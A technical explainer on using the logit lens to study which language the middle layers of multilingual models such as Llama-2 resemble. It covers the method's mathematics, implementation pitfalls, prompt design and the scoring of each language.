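# Using the logit lens to see which language a multilingual model's hidden layers resemble

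## What the logit lens reads, and what question it is asked

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. The model normally turns its internal numbers into a prediction of the next word only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same step at earlier layers, which gives a list of probable next words for each layer. Since 2024, researchers have used it to study whether multilingual models pass through English before answering in another language.

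The standard example comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a study of Meta's open Llama-2 models by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They gave the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, a few French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and then the French word "fleur" with the translation left blank. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first. Although the prompt contains no English, the middle layers, decoded with the lens, give the English word "flower", and 花 replaces it only near the end.

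Readings like this one fit a belief that was already common. Wendler and colleagues quote a claim from a 2023 news report on Estonian that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Whether the lens supports that belief depends on what it measures, and understanding that requires knowing the parts of the model.

### From text to a probability for each token

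Llama-2 is a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments, single characters or raw bytes from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens beforehand. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and covers some languages much better than others. For example, the character 花 has its own token, but only one of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried fitted into a single token.

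This affects what the lens can show, because it outputs tokens. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, give a French-to-Chinese example in which the expected answer, 准备 ("preparation"), begins with a single-byte token. At that position, the middle layers of Llama-2 decode to the English fragment "prepar".

For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2). The layers, 32 of them in that model, then update the vector one after another:

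$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for position *i* after layer *j*. The function $f_j$ computes the layer's update from the states at position *i* and all earlier positions, which is how information from the rest of the prompt reaches position *i*. Each layer adds its update to the previous state, and the sum still has *d* numbers. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of it.

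Training adjusts all the layers together so that the last hidden state at position *i* predicts the token at position *i* + 1 well. The "fleur" prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the hidden states at that position, which is where one applies the lens, should end up encoding whatever comes after the quotation mark.

To get from the last hidden state to a prediction, the model first applies the final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, the gain. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix *U*, which has one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each token, its logit, and the score is high when the token's row and the hidden state point in similar directions. Softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

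$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h), \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The exponential magnifies small differences. A token whose logit is 3 points above another's comes out about 20 times as probable.

Entropy, $-\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$, measures how spread out the resulting distribution is. It is zero when a single token has all the probability, and with 32,000 tokens it cannot exceed about 15 bits. Wendler and colleagues measured around 14 bits in the early layers of Llama-2, the same entropy as a uniform distribution over about 16,000 tokens. Some token still has the highest probability at 14 bits, but its identity means very little.

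### Decoding a layer early

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as the model's ordinary output step, including normalisation, applied to an earlier hidden state instead of the last one. This is possible because every layer produces a vector of the same length, so the unembedding matrix can multiply the state after layer 10 just as it can the state after layer 32. The method requires no training and no extra parameters.

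The equations in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) make plain what the shortcut leaves out. In a model with *m* layers, the last hidden state is the state after layer *j* plus everything that the later layers add. In the notation used above, the ordinary output and the lens reading at layer *j* are:

$$\text{output: } U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{lens: } U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(j)}\big)$$

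The logit lens drops the sum of the later layers' updates, which gives the model's prediction at the chosen layer "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). In an ordinary run, later layers always add something, so this prediction is a counterfactual that the analyst computes and the model never acts on.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, applying it to a 48-layer version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The test text included the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, the model's successor. The first layers decoded to nonsense or to shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the model there was usually a decent guess, which the remaining layers refined. After the words "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", while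 the next word in the abstract is "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, while the abstract has "billion".

Two other observations about GPT-2 are relevant to multilingual models. First, the decoded states almost never resembled the input token, and after the first layer they already looked more like the eventual output. Second, when a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word available somewhere in its hidden states to copy it, so Nostalgebraist called the lens's view partial.

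The logit lens won't necessarily produce readable output from a model's middle layers. A model could rotate its hidden states in every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would make the same predictions as GPT-2, with vectors of the same length, but its middle layers would decode to nonsense. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons to expect readable middle layers in real transformers. First, each layer adds to the hidden state, so the easy default is to leave it mostly unchanged. Second, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason is a guarantee. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a lens with a trained correction for each layer.

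### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

The GPT-2 examples were in English throughout, so nobody had to ask which language a middle layer resembled. For multilingual models Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, set out three possibilities:

- The model operates in a space centred on English, or on whichever language dominated its training.
- The model operates in a language-neutral space, in which "flower", "fleur" and 花 share a representation that belongs to none of the three languages.
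- The model operates in a space specific to the language of the input.

Wendler and colleagues note that systems often do well when they explicitly translate a prompt into English, work on it there and translate the answer back, so training might have produced the same shortcut inside the model. English would then be a pivot language, one that the model passes through even though neither the input nor the output uses it. They worry that a hidden pivot could carry English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor into answers in other languages. If there is no pivot, we need another explanation for how a model trained on so little Chinese can write it.

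The logit lens shows no French in the middle layers for "fleur", although it should if the model were processing the word in the input language. Wendler and colleagues left the input language out of their translation plots because its probability was zero throughout.

The English-centred and language-neutral hypotheses are much harder to tell apart with the logit lens. English-centred processing would decode to "flower", but a language-neutral state could also decode to "flower", because the lens can only decode states into tokens. In a model trained mostly on English, the state for the concept of a flower might well lie slightly closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for 花. Softmax would then make this small difference look like an overwhelming preference. Wendler and colleagues favour roughly this account, in which the model's internal lingua franca is concepts that are biased towards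 English.

Schut and colleagues count that study as evidence for a language-neutral space, but they argue for an English-centred one based on their own experiments with longer stretches of text. Later papers also disagree. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*) question the English-centred assumption, citing recent results in which models do better in another language than in English on some tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*) find that predictions evolve through the layers in much the same way across languages, and broadly as they do in English. They take this to suggest an English-centred pathway.

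Part of this disagreement is probably about wording, since "a concept space biased towards English" and "an English-centred space" could describe the same geometry. The substantive question is whether removing or altering the English component would change the model's answer. The lens cannot settle that because it only reads hidden states.

### Latent language is an estimate

The usual name for what these studies look for is the model's latent language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, give the term a careful definition. Let *Z* stand for the language of a hidden state *h*. A probe, meaning any procedure that assigns a language to a hidden state, produces an estimate

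$$q(\ell) \approx \Pr(Z = \ell \mid h)$$

for each candidate language ℓ. Nobody observes *Z*, and there may be no such variable inside the model. The latent language is therefore the language that a given probe assigns, and another probe may assign a different one to the same state. This happens in practice. When Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with a geometric probe, which assigns a language by where a state lies among states recorded from texts in known languages, the lens leaned more towards English.

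Saying that a model reasons in English goes beyond the measurement that its middle layers decode to English words, because it makes a claim about how the model produces its answer. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) put "think" in quotation marks and define it by the measurement alone, so that the middle layers "think" in a language if they give it higher probabilities when decoded. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, likewise treats its lens readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence. Titles and abstracts are often less careful about this distinction.

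Logits depend only on how far a hidden state points along the rows of the unembedding matrix. Any part of the state that is perpendicular to all of those rows adds nothing to any logit, so the lens can't detect it, but later layers can still use it. In practice the separation is a matter of degree, and Wendler and colleagues found that much of the middle-layer state in Llama-2 points in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. "Flower" can therefore have the highest logit while most of the vector carries other information, such as the context of the prompt or the fact that the answer should be in Chinese.

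A second source of error is assigning tokens to languages, since a token can belong to more than one. The token "an" is common in English, French and German. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports only English against non-English. A latent language reading therefore reflects these ambiguities as well as the contents of the hidden state.

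### Which models one can examine

The lens needs the hidden state after each layer, the gain of the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Anyone can get these from a model with open weights (published parameters). A company that sells access to a model through a chat window or an API normally provides none of them, and Wendler and colleagues concede that their method reveals little about such models. A general claim that "AI thinks in English" therefore rests on a sample that excludes many of the most widely used systems.

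The open models also differ a great deal in what they learned from. Zhong and colleagues distinguish English-dominated models, English-dominated models that someone has trained further on a second language, and models trained from scratch on a more balanced mixture. They list these shares of the training text:

| Kind | Model | English | Second language | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-dominated | Llama-2 | 89.7% | Japanese, 0.1% | scratch |
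| Further trained | Swallow | 10% | Japanese, 90% | Llama-2 |
| Further trained | ChineseLLaMA2 | 0% | Chinese, 100% | Llama-2 |
| Further trained | Claire-Mistral | 0% | French, 100% | Mistral |
| Further trained | SambaLingo-Arabic | 25% | Arabic, 75% | Llama-2 |
| Balanced | LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | Japanese, 48.6% | scratch |
| Balanced | Lucie | 33.3% | French, 32.1% | scratch |
| Balanced | Jais | 59.0% | Arabic, 29.4% | scratch |
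| Balanced | Baichuan2 | undisclosed | Chinese, undisclosed | scratch |

Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so even the 0.13 percent that was Chinese came to 2.6 billion tokens. For the further-trained models, the language percentages cover only the second stage of training. Zhong and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that Swallow's second stage used 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount already used to train Llama-2. Over both stages, about 86 percent of Swallow's training text was English and a little over 4 percent was Japanese, so it is a "Japanese" model mainly in the sense that Japanese came last. The label "balanced" is also loose, since Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic.

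Some models fit none of the three kinds. Aya-23, one of the four that Schut and colleagues examined, was trained on 23 languages. Developers often do not publish the full mixture of their training data, so Bayazit and colleagues had to rank their models by stand-ins such as accuracy on multilingual exam questions. In their comparisons, "more multilingual" therefore describes how well a model performs across languages, which may not match the mix of languages in its training data.

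## Computing the readout at every layer

For a model with open weights, a logit-lens reading takes little more than one ordinary run on the prompt. The analyst stores the hidden state after each layer at the last prompt token, puts each stored state through the model's output step (final normalisation, unembedding matrix, softmax), and records the top few tokens, their probabilities and the entropy. Most papers write $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, so the reading at layer *j* is

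$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(j)})\big)$$

The usual way to store the states is with a hook, a function that the software calls each time a layer finishes. The online textbook *Foundation Model Engineering* gives code for Llama-2 that attaches a hook to every layer, runs the prompt once, and passes each captured state through the model's own normalisation and output modules. Calling those modules is safer than rewriting them because their details differ between model families.

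Llama-2's 32 layers and 32,000-token vocabulary produce about a million probabilities per prompt. Storing them all for a thousand prompts takes 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, so it is sensible to decide in advance what to keep. Besides the top tokens, nostalgebraist's original post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), tracked the rank of the model's final top guess at each earlier layer. The rank shows when the eventual answer has already climbed to third or tenth place, which a list of each layer's top token would miss.

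### Normalisation and gain, with an invented example

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use root-mean-square normalisation. It divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its *d* numbers and then multiplies each dimension by its gain *g*:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2}}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. GPT-2 uses an older variant, layer normalisation, which also first subtracts the mean of the *d* numbers and adds a learned offset at the end.

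An invented model with two-dimensional hidden states and four tokens shows what each part does. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "flower", (1, 2) for 花, (1, −1) for "fleur" and (0, 0) for "le". The prompt asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur", and the state after some middle layer is (1.3, 0.2). Its root mean square is about 0.93, so with a gain of 1 in both dimensions the normalised state is (1.398, 0.215). Multiplying by the four rows gives logits of 2.80, 1.83, 1.18 and 0, which softmax turns into the probabilities in the first row of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation for a late state, (0.4, 1.3), and for a different gain.

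| State | Gain | flower | 花 | fleur | le | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (1.3, 0.2) | (1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Late (0.4, 1.3) | (1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Middle (1.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 2) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.73 |
| Late (0.4, 1.3) | (0.5, 2) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

With a gain of 1, the model appears to go from English to Chinese, but with a gain of (0.5, 2), 花 already leads at the middle layer. If the model's real gain is (0.5, 2), an analyst who leaves it out will report that the middle layer is English, even though the model's own output step would rank 花 first there. Training fits the rows of the unembedding matrix to vectors that have already been multiplied by the gain, so there is no reason to expect sensible logits without it.

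Leaving out the division multiplies all the logits at a layer by the same positive number, which changes how far apart they are but not their order. Suppose the middle state were one tenth as long, (0.13, 0.02). With the division, the normalised state and the first row of the table would stay the same. Without it, the four probabilities would be 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. "Flower" would still come first, but any statistic based on probabilities or entropy would depend on the length of the vector.

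### How papers describe this step

Bayazit and colleagues apply the final normalisation before the unembedding matrix, as do Qian and Scherrer (2026) in *Language Defaults Before Content*, a study of how three models select an output language. Other descriptions are harder to reconcile with the formula.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) write the logits as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state. They use the state "before layer normalization" and credit this to nostalgebraist. But the first logit-lens plots, in *interpreting GPT*, use states "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation", which presumably means that the states were normalised but the gain and offset were not applied.

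Trinley and colleagues' wording could mean that they stored unnormalised states and normalised them later, as is standard, or that they never normalised them. This matters for their results because they apply a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Without normalisation, a layer whose hidden states have small norms would give such a flat distribution that hardly any token could reach 0.1, however the tokens were ranked.

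Schut and colleagues place the normalisation differently, writing $W_u h_l(\mathrm{norm}(x))$, where *x* is the model's input. Read literally, this normalises the input, not the hidden state. It is probably a slip of notation, but we can't determine from the formula what the program did. That would have to be checked in the code, which Bayazit and colleagues have released for their own work.

Teaching materials also differ in how they treat normalisation. A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University describes the lens as the unembedding matrix applied "directly" to intermediate states, while a code comment in *Foundation Model Engineering* calls the normalisation crucial. Someone who implements the lens from the Bau Lab description could easily leave the normalisation out.

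### Other choices that change the reading

The hidden state after a layer is the running sum once both attention and the feed-forward network have added their updates. Software often gives access to the output of each part as well, but decoding one of those outputs shows only which tokens' scores that part raises or lowers, not what the full hidden state decodes to. It is also easy to confuse a layer's input with its output. The input to layer *j* is the output of layer *j* − 1, so this mistake shifts the whole curve by one layer. The shift matters when, as in Qian and Scherrer, the claim concerns the order of two events one layer apart.

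When a prompt ends just before the answer, the last token is the obvious place to read. Qian and Scherrer end every translation prompt with the name of the target language and a colon, so the readings always come from the same kind of token. Chat formatting complicates this by adding control tokens after the user's text. Bayazit and colleagues ignore the control tokens and read at the end of the original task text. This keeps the position comparable between a chat model and its base model, although a chat model in normal use starts its answer only after the control tokens.

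Running prompts in batches can also spoil a reading, because software adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt holds padding instead of the end of the question. A reading from that position is worthless but may still look like a plausible list of tokens.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so two different logits in that range can round to the same value, and a single rounding step changes the ratio of two probabilities by 13 percent. Doing the normalisation, the multiplication by the unembedding matrix and the softmax in 32-bit numbers avoids these rounding errors in the readout, but doesn't remove errors already accumulated in the layers. Qian and Scherrer ran their interventions in bfloat16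 and warn that their results might differ numerically from those of the programs that produced their baseline scores.

Google's Gemma 2 models cap their logits after the unembedding matrix, replacing each logit *z* by $30\tanh(z/30)$ to keep it between −30 and 30. The cap preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks the gaps between large logits. For example, logits of 30 and 25 become about 22.8 and 20.5, so the first token goes from being 148 times as probable as the second to about 11 times. The cap therefore changes summed probabilities and entropies, but not which token ranks first. The formula in Schut and colleagues, used for Gemma-2-27B and other models, records only the top token, so the cap doesn't affect its result. Some other models multiply every logit by a fixed constant, which has a similar effect.

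*interpreting GPT* numbers GPT-2's 48 layers from 0 to 47, as most software does, so "layer 12" can mean the twelfth layer or the thirteenth. Some software also includes the token vectors from before the first layer at the start of the list it returns, so a model with 32 layers gives 33 entries.

Comparing layers across models requires relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 24 is at a relative depth of 0.71 in Qian and Scherrer's 34-layer Gemma model and 0.75 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Relative depth also depends on how the layers are numbered. Qian and Scherrer appear to number Gemma's layers from 0 to 33, so layer 16, which they list at 0.47, is the seventeenth layer, and exactly half the layers have run by the end of it. Bayazit and colleagues avoid some of this false precision by also grouping layers into early (below 0.25), middle, and late (0.75 and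 above). Equal relative depth does not mean that two models have reached the same stage of processing.

### Software

nnterp is a Python package with a ready-made logit lens. Clément Dumas created it on top of NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal states, which both Bayazit and colleagues and Qian and Scherrer used. Model families have different names for the same parts, so nnterp gives the layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix standard names and by default checks the renaming when it loads a model. Its `logit_lens` function returns the next-token probabilities at every layer for the last token of each prompt. A separate function, `project_on_vocab`, decodes any hidden state that the user supplies, and its documentation states that it applies the last normalisation first. For some models the computation can run on a remote server. One of the package's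 shortcuts for getting next-token probabilities assumes padding on the left, so the user has to set this when batching prompts.

Dumas contrasts nnterp, which keeps the original Hugging Face code, with TransformerLens, an older library that reimplements each model. TransformerLens can also multiply the gain into the unembedding matrix in advance, which is called folding. This is harmless if the program then leaves the gain out of the normalisation. The Tuned Lens package, which offers both the plain logit lens and the trained version, applies the final normalisation itself, so its tutorial loads the TransformerLens model with folding switched off. Applying the gain twice would be as bad as omitting it. In the invented model with a gain of (0.5, 2), applying it twice would give 花 0.69 and "flower" 0.17 for the middle state, when the correct values are 0.43 and 0.36.

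Other tools differ in what they return. The tutorial *01 logit lens*, for the package mlxterp, reports logits, so the user has to apply the softmax before calculating entropy or comparing with published probabilities. According to a warning in the *logit lens* class in EasyEdit, a toolkit for editing what models have learned, the class returns the reading only for the last step if the model generates several tokens, so a user who wants the first token of the answer has to stop after one step.

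### Checking the last layer

The correct result is known only after the last layer *m*. There the lens performs the same calculation as the model, so $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(m)}))$ must equal the model's real output probabilities at that position, up to rounding. Comparing the two takes a few lines of code and should be the first step with any new model or tool.

The comparison should cover all the logits, or at least the whole probability distribution, because comparing only the top token would miss the most important error in the invented example. When the real gain is (0.5, 2), the model's output gives 花 a probability of 0.99, and a lens without the gain gives it 0.86. The top token is 花 in both cases, but the same lens makes the middle layer look English when it should look Chinese.

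A full comparison also exposes a missing cap, a reading from a padding token and a gain applied twice. The gain can be applied twice even with correct lens code, if the software returns a final hidden state that is already normalised. The last layer then fails the check while all the earlier layers are right, and the remedy is to take the state directly from the last layer with a hook.

Rounding makes exact equality unlikely in bfloat16, so it helps to run the check once with the whole model in 32-bit numbers, where any remaining difference should be tiny. The check doesn't catch numbering mistakes, because the last state is still the last state. Finding them requires comparing the number of stored states with the number of layers. The check also doesn't test whether the output step suits the states of earlier layers.

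## Choosing prompts and scoring each language

The lens gives a probability for every token at every layer, but some tokens, such as "an", belong to several languages. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by designing prompts whose correct next token is obvious and belongs to only one language. At each layer, the analyst then needs to look up only the few tokens that begin the correct answer or its translation into English or another candidate language.

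### Three kinds of prompt

The "fleur" example is a translation prompt. One of its four completed examples and the unfinished line look like this:

```
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

A repetition prompt has the same layout, but both sides are in the same language and the model only has to copy the word:

```
中文: "雪" - 中文: "雪"
中文: "花" - 中文: "
```

In a cloze prompt, the model sees two completed examples and then fills a gap in a sentence. GPT-4 wrote an English sentence beginning with each word. Wendler and colleagues then blanked out the word and translated the sentence into the other languages. For "flower", the English version is 'A "___" is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens.' The prompt ends with "Answer:" and an opening quotation mark.

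Translation and cloze prompts require the model to use the word's meaning, while it can in principle repeat a word by copying characters. Cloze is the hardest to score because a description rarely fits only one word. "Rose" would also complete the sentence about gardens, and a score that counts only "flower" would miss it. The smallest Llama-2 got none of the Estonian cloze answers right, and Wendler and colleagues suggest that accepting synonyms, or having human experts write the sentences, might have raised the success rate. If the model fails the task, its middle layers can't show how it reaches a correct answer, so any plot of language scores should include the success rate after the last layer.

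Prompts that test whether English is a pivot should also contain no English. Bayazit and colleagues exclude English as a source and target language in their main translation plots but keep it as a candidate for the middle layers. Trinley and colleagues' layer plots for Aya-23 and two other models use English-to-Chinese translation. English in the middle layers is weak evidence of a pivot there, because it would also appear if the model worked in the input language.

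### Which words to test

Wendler and colleagues collected 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that have their own token in Llama-2's vocabulary and a single-token English translation. They translated these into German, French and Russian with the machine translation service DeepL, using the cloze sentences as context to distinguish homonyms. They then discarded every word that shares its first token with its English counterpart, such as French "photographier", which starts with the token "photo", as "photograph" does. They also dropped words that DeepL translated differently with and without the cloze sentence. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

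The filter makes it possible to tell French from English, but it removes more than half of the French list. The remaining French words are those that look least like English, so results for them may not carry over to the rest of the vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues keep words with shared beginnings, so their list is closer to ordinary French, but a reading of "photo" then counts towards both languages.

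The Chinese list is also unusual because every word on it is a single character with its own token, whereas many Chinese words have two characters. Zhong and colleagues use two-character words because the meaning of a single character is often unclear. They took 166 word pairs from a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. The words in each pair have the same meaning but different written forms, such as Japanese 原則 and Chinese 原则 ("principle").

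The number of prompts can overstate how much independent data such lists provide. Wendler and colleagues base their main Chinese translation plot on 353 prompts (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian). The Chinese answers come from the same list each time, so many appear two or three times. Confidence intervals that treat all 353 prompts as independent are therefore probably too narrow. It would be safer to resample by word, keeping each word's prompts together.

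### The first-token score

Even with a well-chosen word, there may be several tokens that can begin it. Llama-2 has separate tokens for many words with and without a leading space, and it also has tokens for fragments of words. Wendler and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin the word. If START(*w*) is the set of these tokens and $w_\ell$ is the correct answer in language ℓ, the first-token score is

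$$s(\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{START}(w_\ell)} P(t)$$

For "flower", the set contains the word itself and prefixes such as "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For 花, it contains the character's own token and the token for E8, the first of the three bytes (E8 8A B1) that represent 花 in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Llama-2 has a token for each possible byte.

An invented distribution for one middle layer shows how the sums work. Each row combines the versions with and without a leading space to keep the table short.

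| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| flower | 0.40 | English |
| flow | 0.08 | English |
| fl | 0.04 | English, French |
| f | 0.03 | English, French |
| fle | 0.01 | French |
| 花 | 0.12 | Chinese |
| byte E8 | 0.06 | Chinese |
| all others | 0.26 | none |

English scores 0.55, Chinese 0.18 and French 0.08. These scores add up to 0.81, but the total probability of the tokens is only 0.74, because "f" and "fl" begin both "flower" and "fleur" and so count towards both English and French. Almost all of the French score comes from these two tokens.

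The definition has further side effects, which are deduced rather than measured. The score for "flower" includes the probability on "f", which may belong to "four", "from" or any of thousands of other words. Probably hardly any of it belongs to "flower". A tokenizer normally splits a given string the same way every time. If it has a token for the whole word, the training text seldom contains "f" followed by "lower", so the model is unlikely to start "flower" that way.

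The byte causes a bigger problem. The first byte of a three-byte character fixes only 4 of the 16 bits that identify the character, so E8 can begin any of 2¹² = 4,096 code points (the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters), all of them Chinese characters. Counting E8 toward 花 therefore gives one word probability that could belong to a word starting with any of those characters. In Llama-2, it is probably wrong to count E8 toward 花 at all. The tokenizer uses bytes only for characters without their own token, and 花 has one, so in ordinary text E8 would begin one of the rarer characters in that range instead.

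Leaving out all the bytes doesn't work either, because Llama-2 has to begin 准备 ("preparation") with the byte E5, as Zhong and colleagues show. Without bytes, the correct answer would score zero even at the last layer. A reasonable compromise is to include a byte only if the tokenizer uses it for that word. One can also compute the score with and without short prefixes and bytes. If the order of the languages changes, the reading depends on those fragments. In the invented example, counting only whole-word tokens lowers English from 0.55 to 0.40 and Chinese from 0.18 to 0.12, so the order stays the same.

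The overlap between "flower" and "fleur" may matter little in practice. In Wendler and colleagues' translation runs, the input language had zero probability throughout. If they scored it by the same rule, the prefixes that French and English words share must have received almost no probability.

### Multiplying through the whole word

The first-token score can't separate 原則 from 原则, since both begin with 原. Choosing pairs with different written forms helps only if the score reads past the shared character. Zhong and colleagues therefore score the whole word. They read the probability of its first token at a given layer, feed that token into the model as if the model had produced it, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and continue to the end. The score is the product

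$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This removes most of the false credit for short prefixes. "F" now contributes to "flower" only to the extent that "lower" follows it. It also makes two-character words usable, which matters for Japanese and Chinese.

However, each extra token multiplies a word's score by another probability below one. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5, a two-token word 0.25 and a four-token word 0.06. English words tend to need the fewest tokens. Schut and colleagues counted tokens for 75 words in each of several languages, and the average per word in Llama-3.1-70B was 1.39 for English, 1.80 for Mandarin, 2.03 for French and 2.12 for German. In Gemma-2-27B the order was the same but the gaps were smaller, with 1.20 for English and 1.62 for German. English words therefore tend to score higher even when the model is equally confident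 about each token in every language.

The penalty also varies between models. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Swallow's vocabulary has 43,176 tokens and LLM-jp's has 96,867, both larger than Llama-2's. Japanese words probably need fewer tokens in the two Japanese-specific models, which would raise their Japanese scores even if the hidden states carried the same information. Training data and tokenizer change together, so the scores don't separate their effects. One could test for the tokenizer's effect by repeating the analysis with only words that have the same number of tokens in all three models.

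A subtler problem is that only the first factor comes from the hidden state at the end of the original prompt. To compute each later factor, the analyst adds the preceding part of the candidate word to the input. Once the input contains "prepar", the ending "ation" is easy to predict, whatever the model was going to answer. The later factors therefore mainly measure how predictable the rest of a word is from its beginning, which helps candidates in any language. Taking the *n*th root of the product would remove the penalty for length, but it would favor long words with predictable endings. Reporting the first factor separately shows how much of the score comes from the state under study.

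### An advantage for words with one token

Tokenization can also affect the probabilities themselves. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) examines subwords near the cutoff for inclusion in a tokenizer's vocabulary and estimates how much inclusion changes a model's output. Models assign significantly more probability to a string when it is a single token than when it is split, and the effect grows during training. The experiments used mostly small models trained only on English, so the size of the effect in a large multilingual model is unknown. If the effect carries over, some of the English lead in the middle layers may come from English words having their own tokens.

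Wendler and colleagues suspected something similar because English came first less clearly in the repetition task, especially for Chinese. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. They suggested that the detour through English is weaker where the language has its own tokens. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well, because Estonian behaved most like Chinese in the repetition task even though hardly any Estonian word had its own token.

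The product lowers the score of a word split into several tokens, while the first-token score may be too high because the word's first token can also begin many other words. If English leads on both of these main scores, neither error alone is likely to explain the lead.

### Adding synonyms

Both scores use one expected word per language, but a concept often has several correct names. Trinley and colleagues sum over synonyms in 13 languages, using words from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). That paper takes its concepts from 200 picturable words on the Basic English list and keeps a set of tokens for each concept in each language.

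That dataset's check for token collisions only ensures that two different concepts paired in an experiment share no tokens in any of the languages. Two languages can still share a token for the same concept, such as "fl" in "flower" and "fleur". Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains between Japanese and Chinese and between French and English.

Finding good synonyms automatically is difficult. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes an attempt to expand a word list with BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary database. Even after filtering, the expansions included too many words. "Acid", for instance, brought in many street names for LSD. With 11 languages, so many words overlapped that very few pairs of concepts remained usable, and the researchers inspected outputs by hand instead. They add that resources for languages such as Welsh and Swahili tend to be of lower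 quality. Summing probabilities over synonyms can therefore favour well-documented languages, because their longer lists include more words that count towards the total.

Trinley and colleagues don't specify whether their threshold of 0.1 applies to each token or to each language's sum. If three synonyms in one language have probabilities of 0.08 each, a threshold on tokens removes all of them, while a threshold on the sum keeps their total of 0.24. Either threshold can hide the pattern that researchers studying a multilingual model are looking for. If ten languages each held 0.09, the plot would show none of them, although together they would hold 90 percent of the probability. Also plotting the scores without a threshold would reveal this.

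### Identifying the language of decoded text

All the scores so far need a known answer, which an ordinary sentence doesn't have. The alternative is to decode text from the layer and then identify its language. Bayazit and colleagues cite *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* as an example of this approach and use a version of it themselves.

Bayazit and colleagues generate short continuations from the intermediate layers in two ways. The first always takes the most probable token. The second draws five samples from the smallest group of tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, which preserves some information about less probable tokens. They pass each continuation to GlotLID, a language identifier that covers many languages with little available text, then reduce its labels to the candidate languages and rescale the results to add up to one. They start in the middle of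 the prompt and combine five successive positions so the result doesn't depend on a single token.

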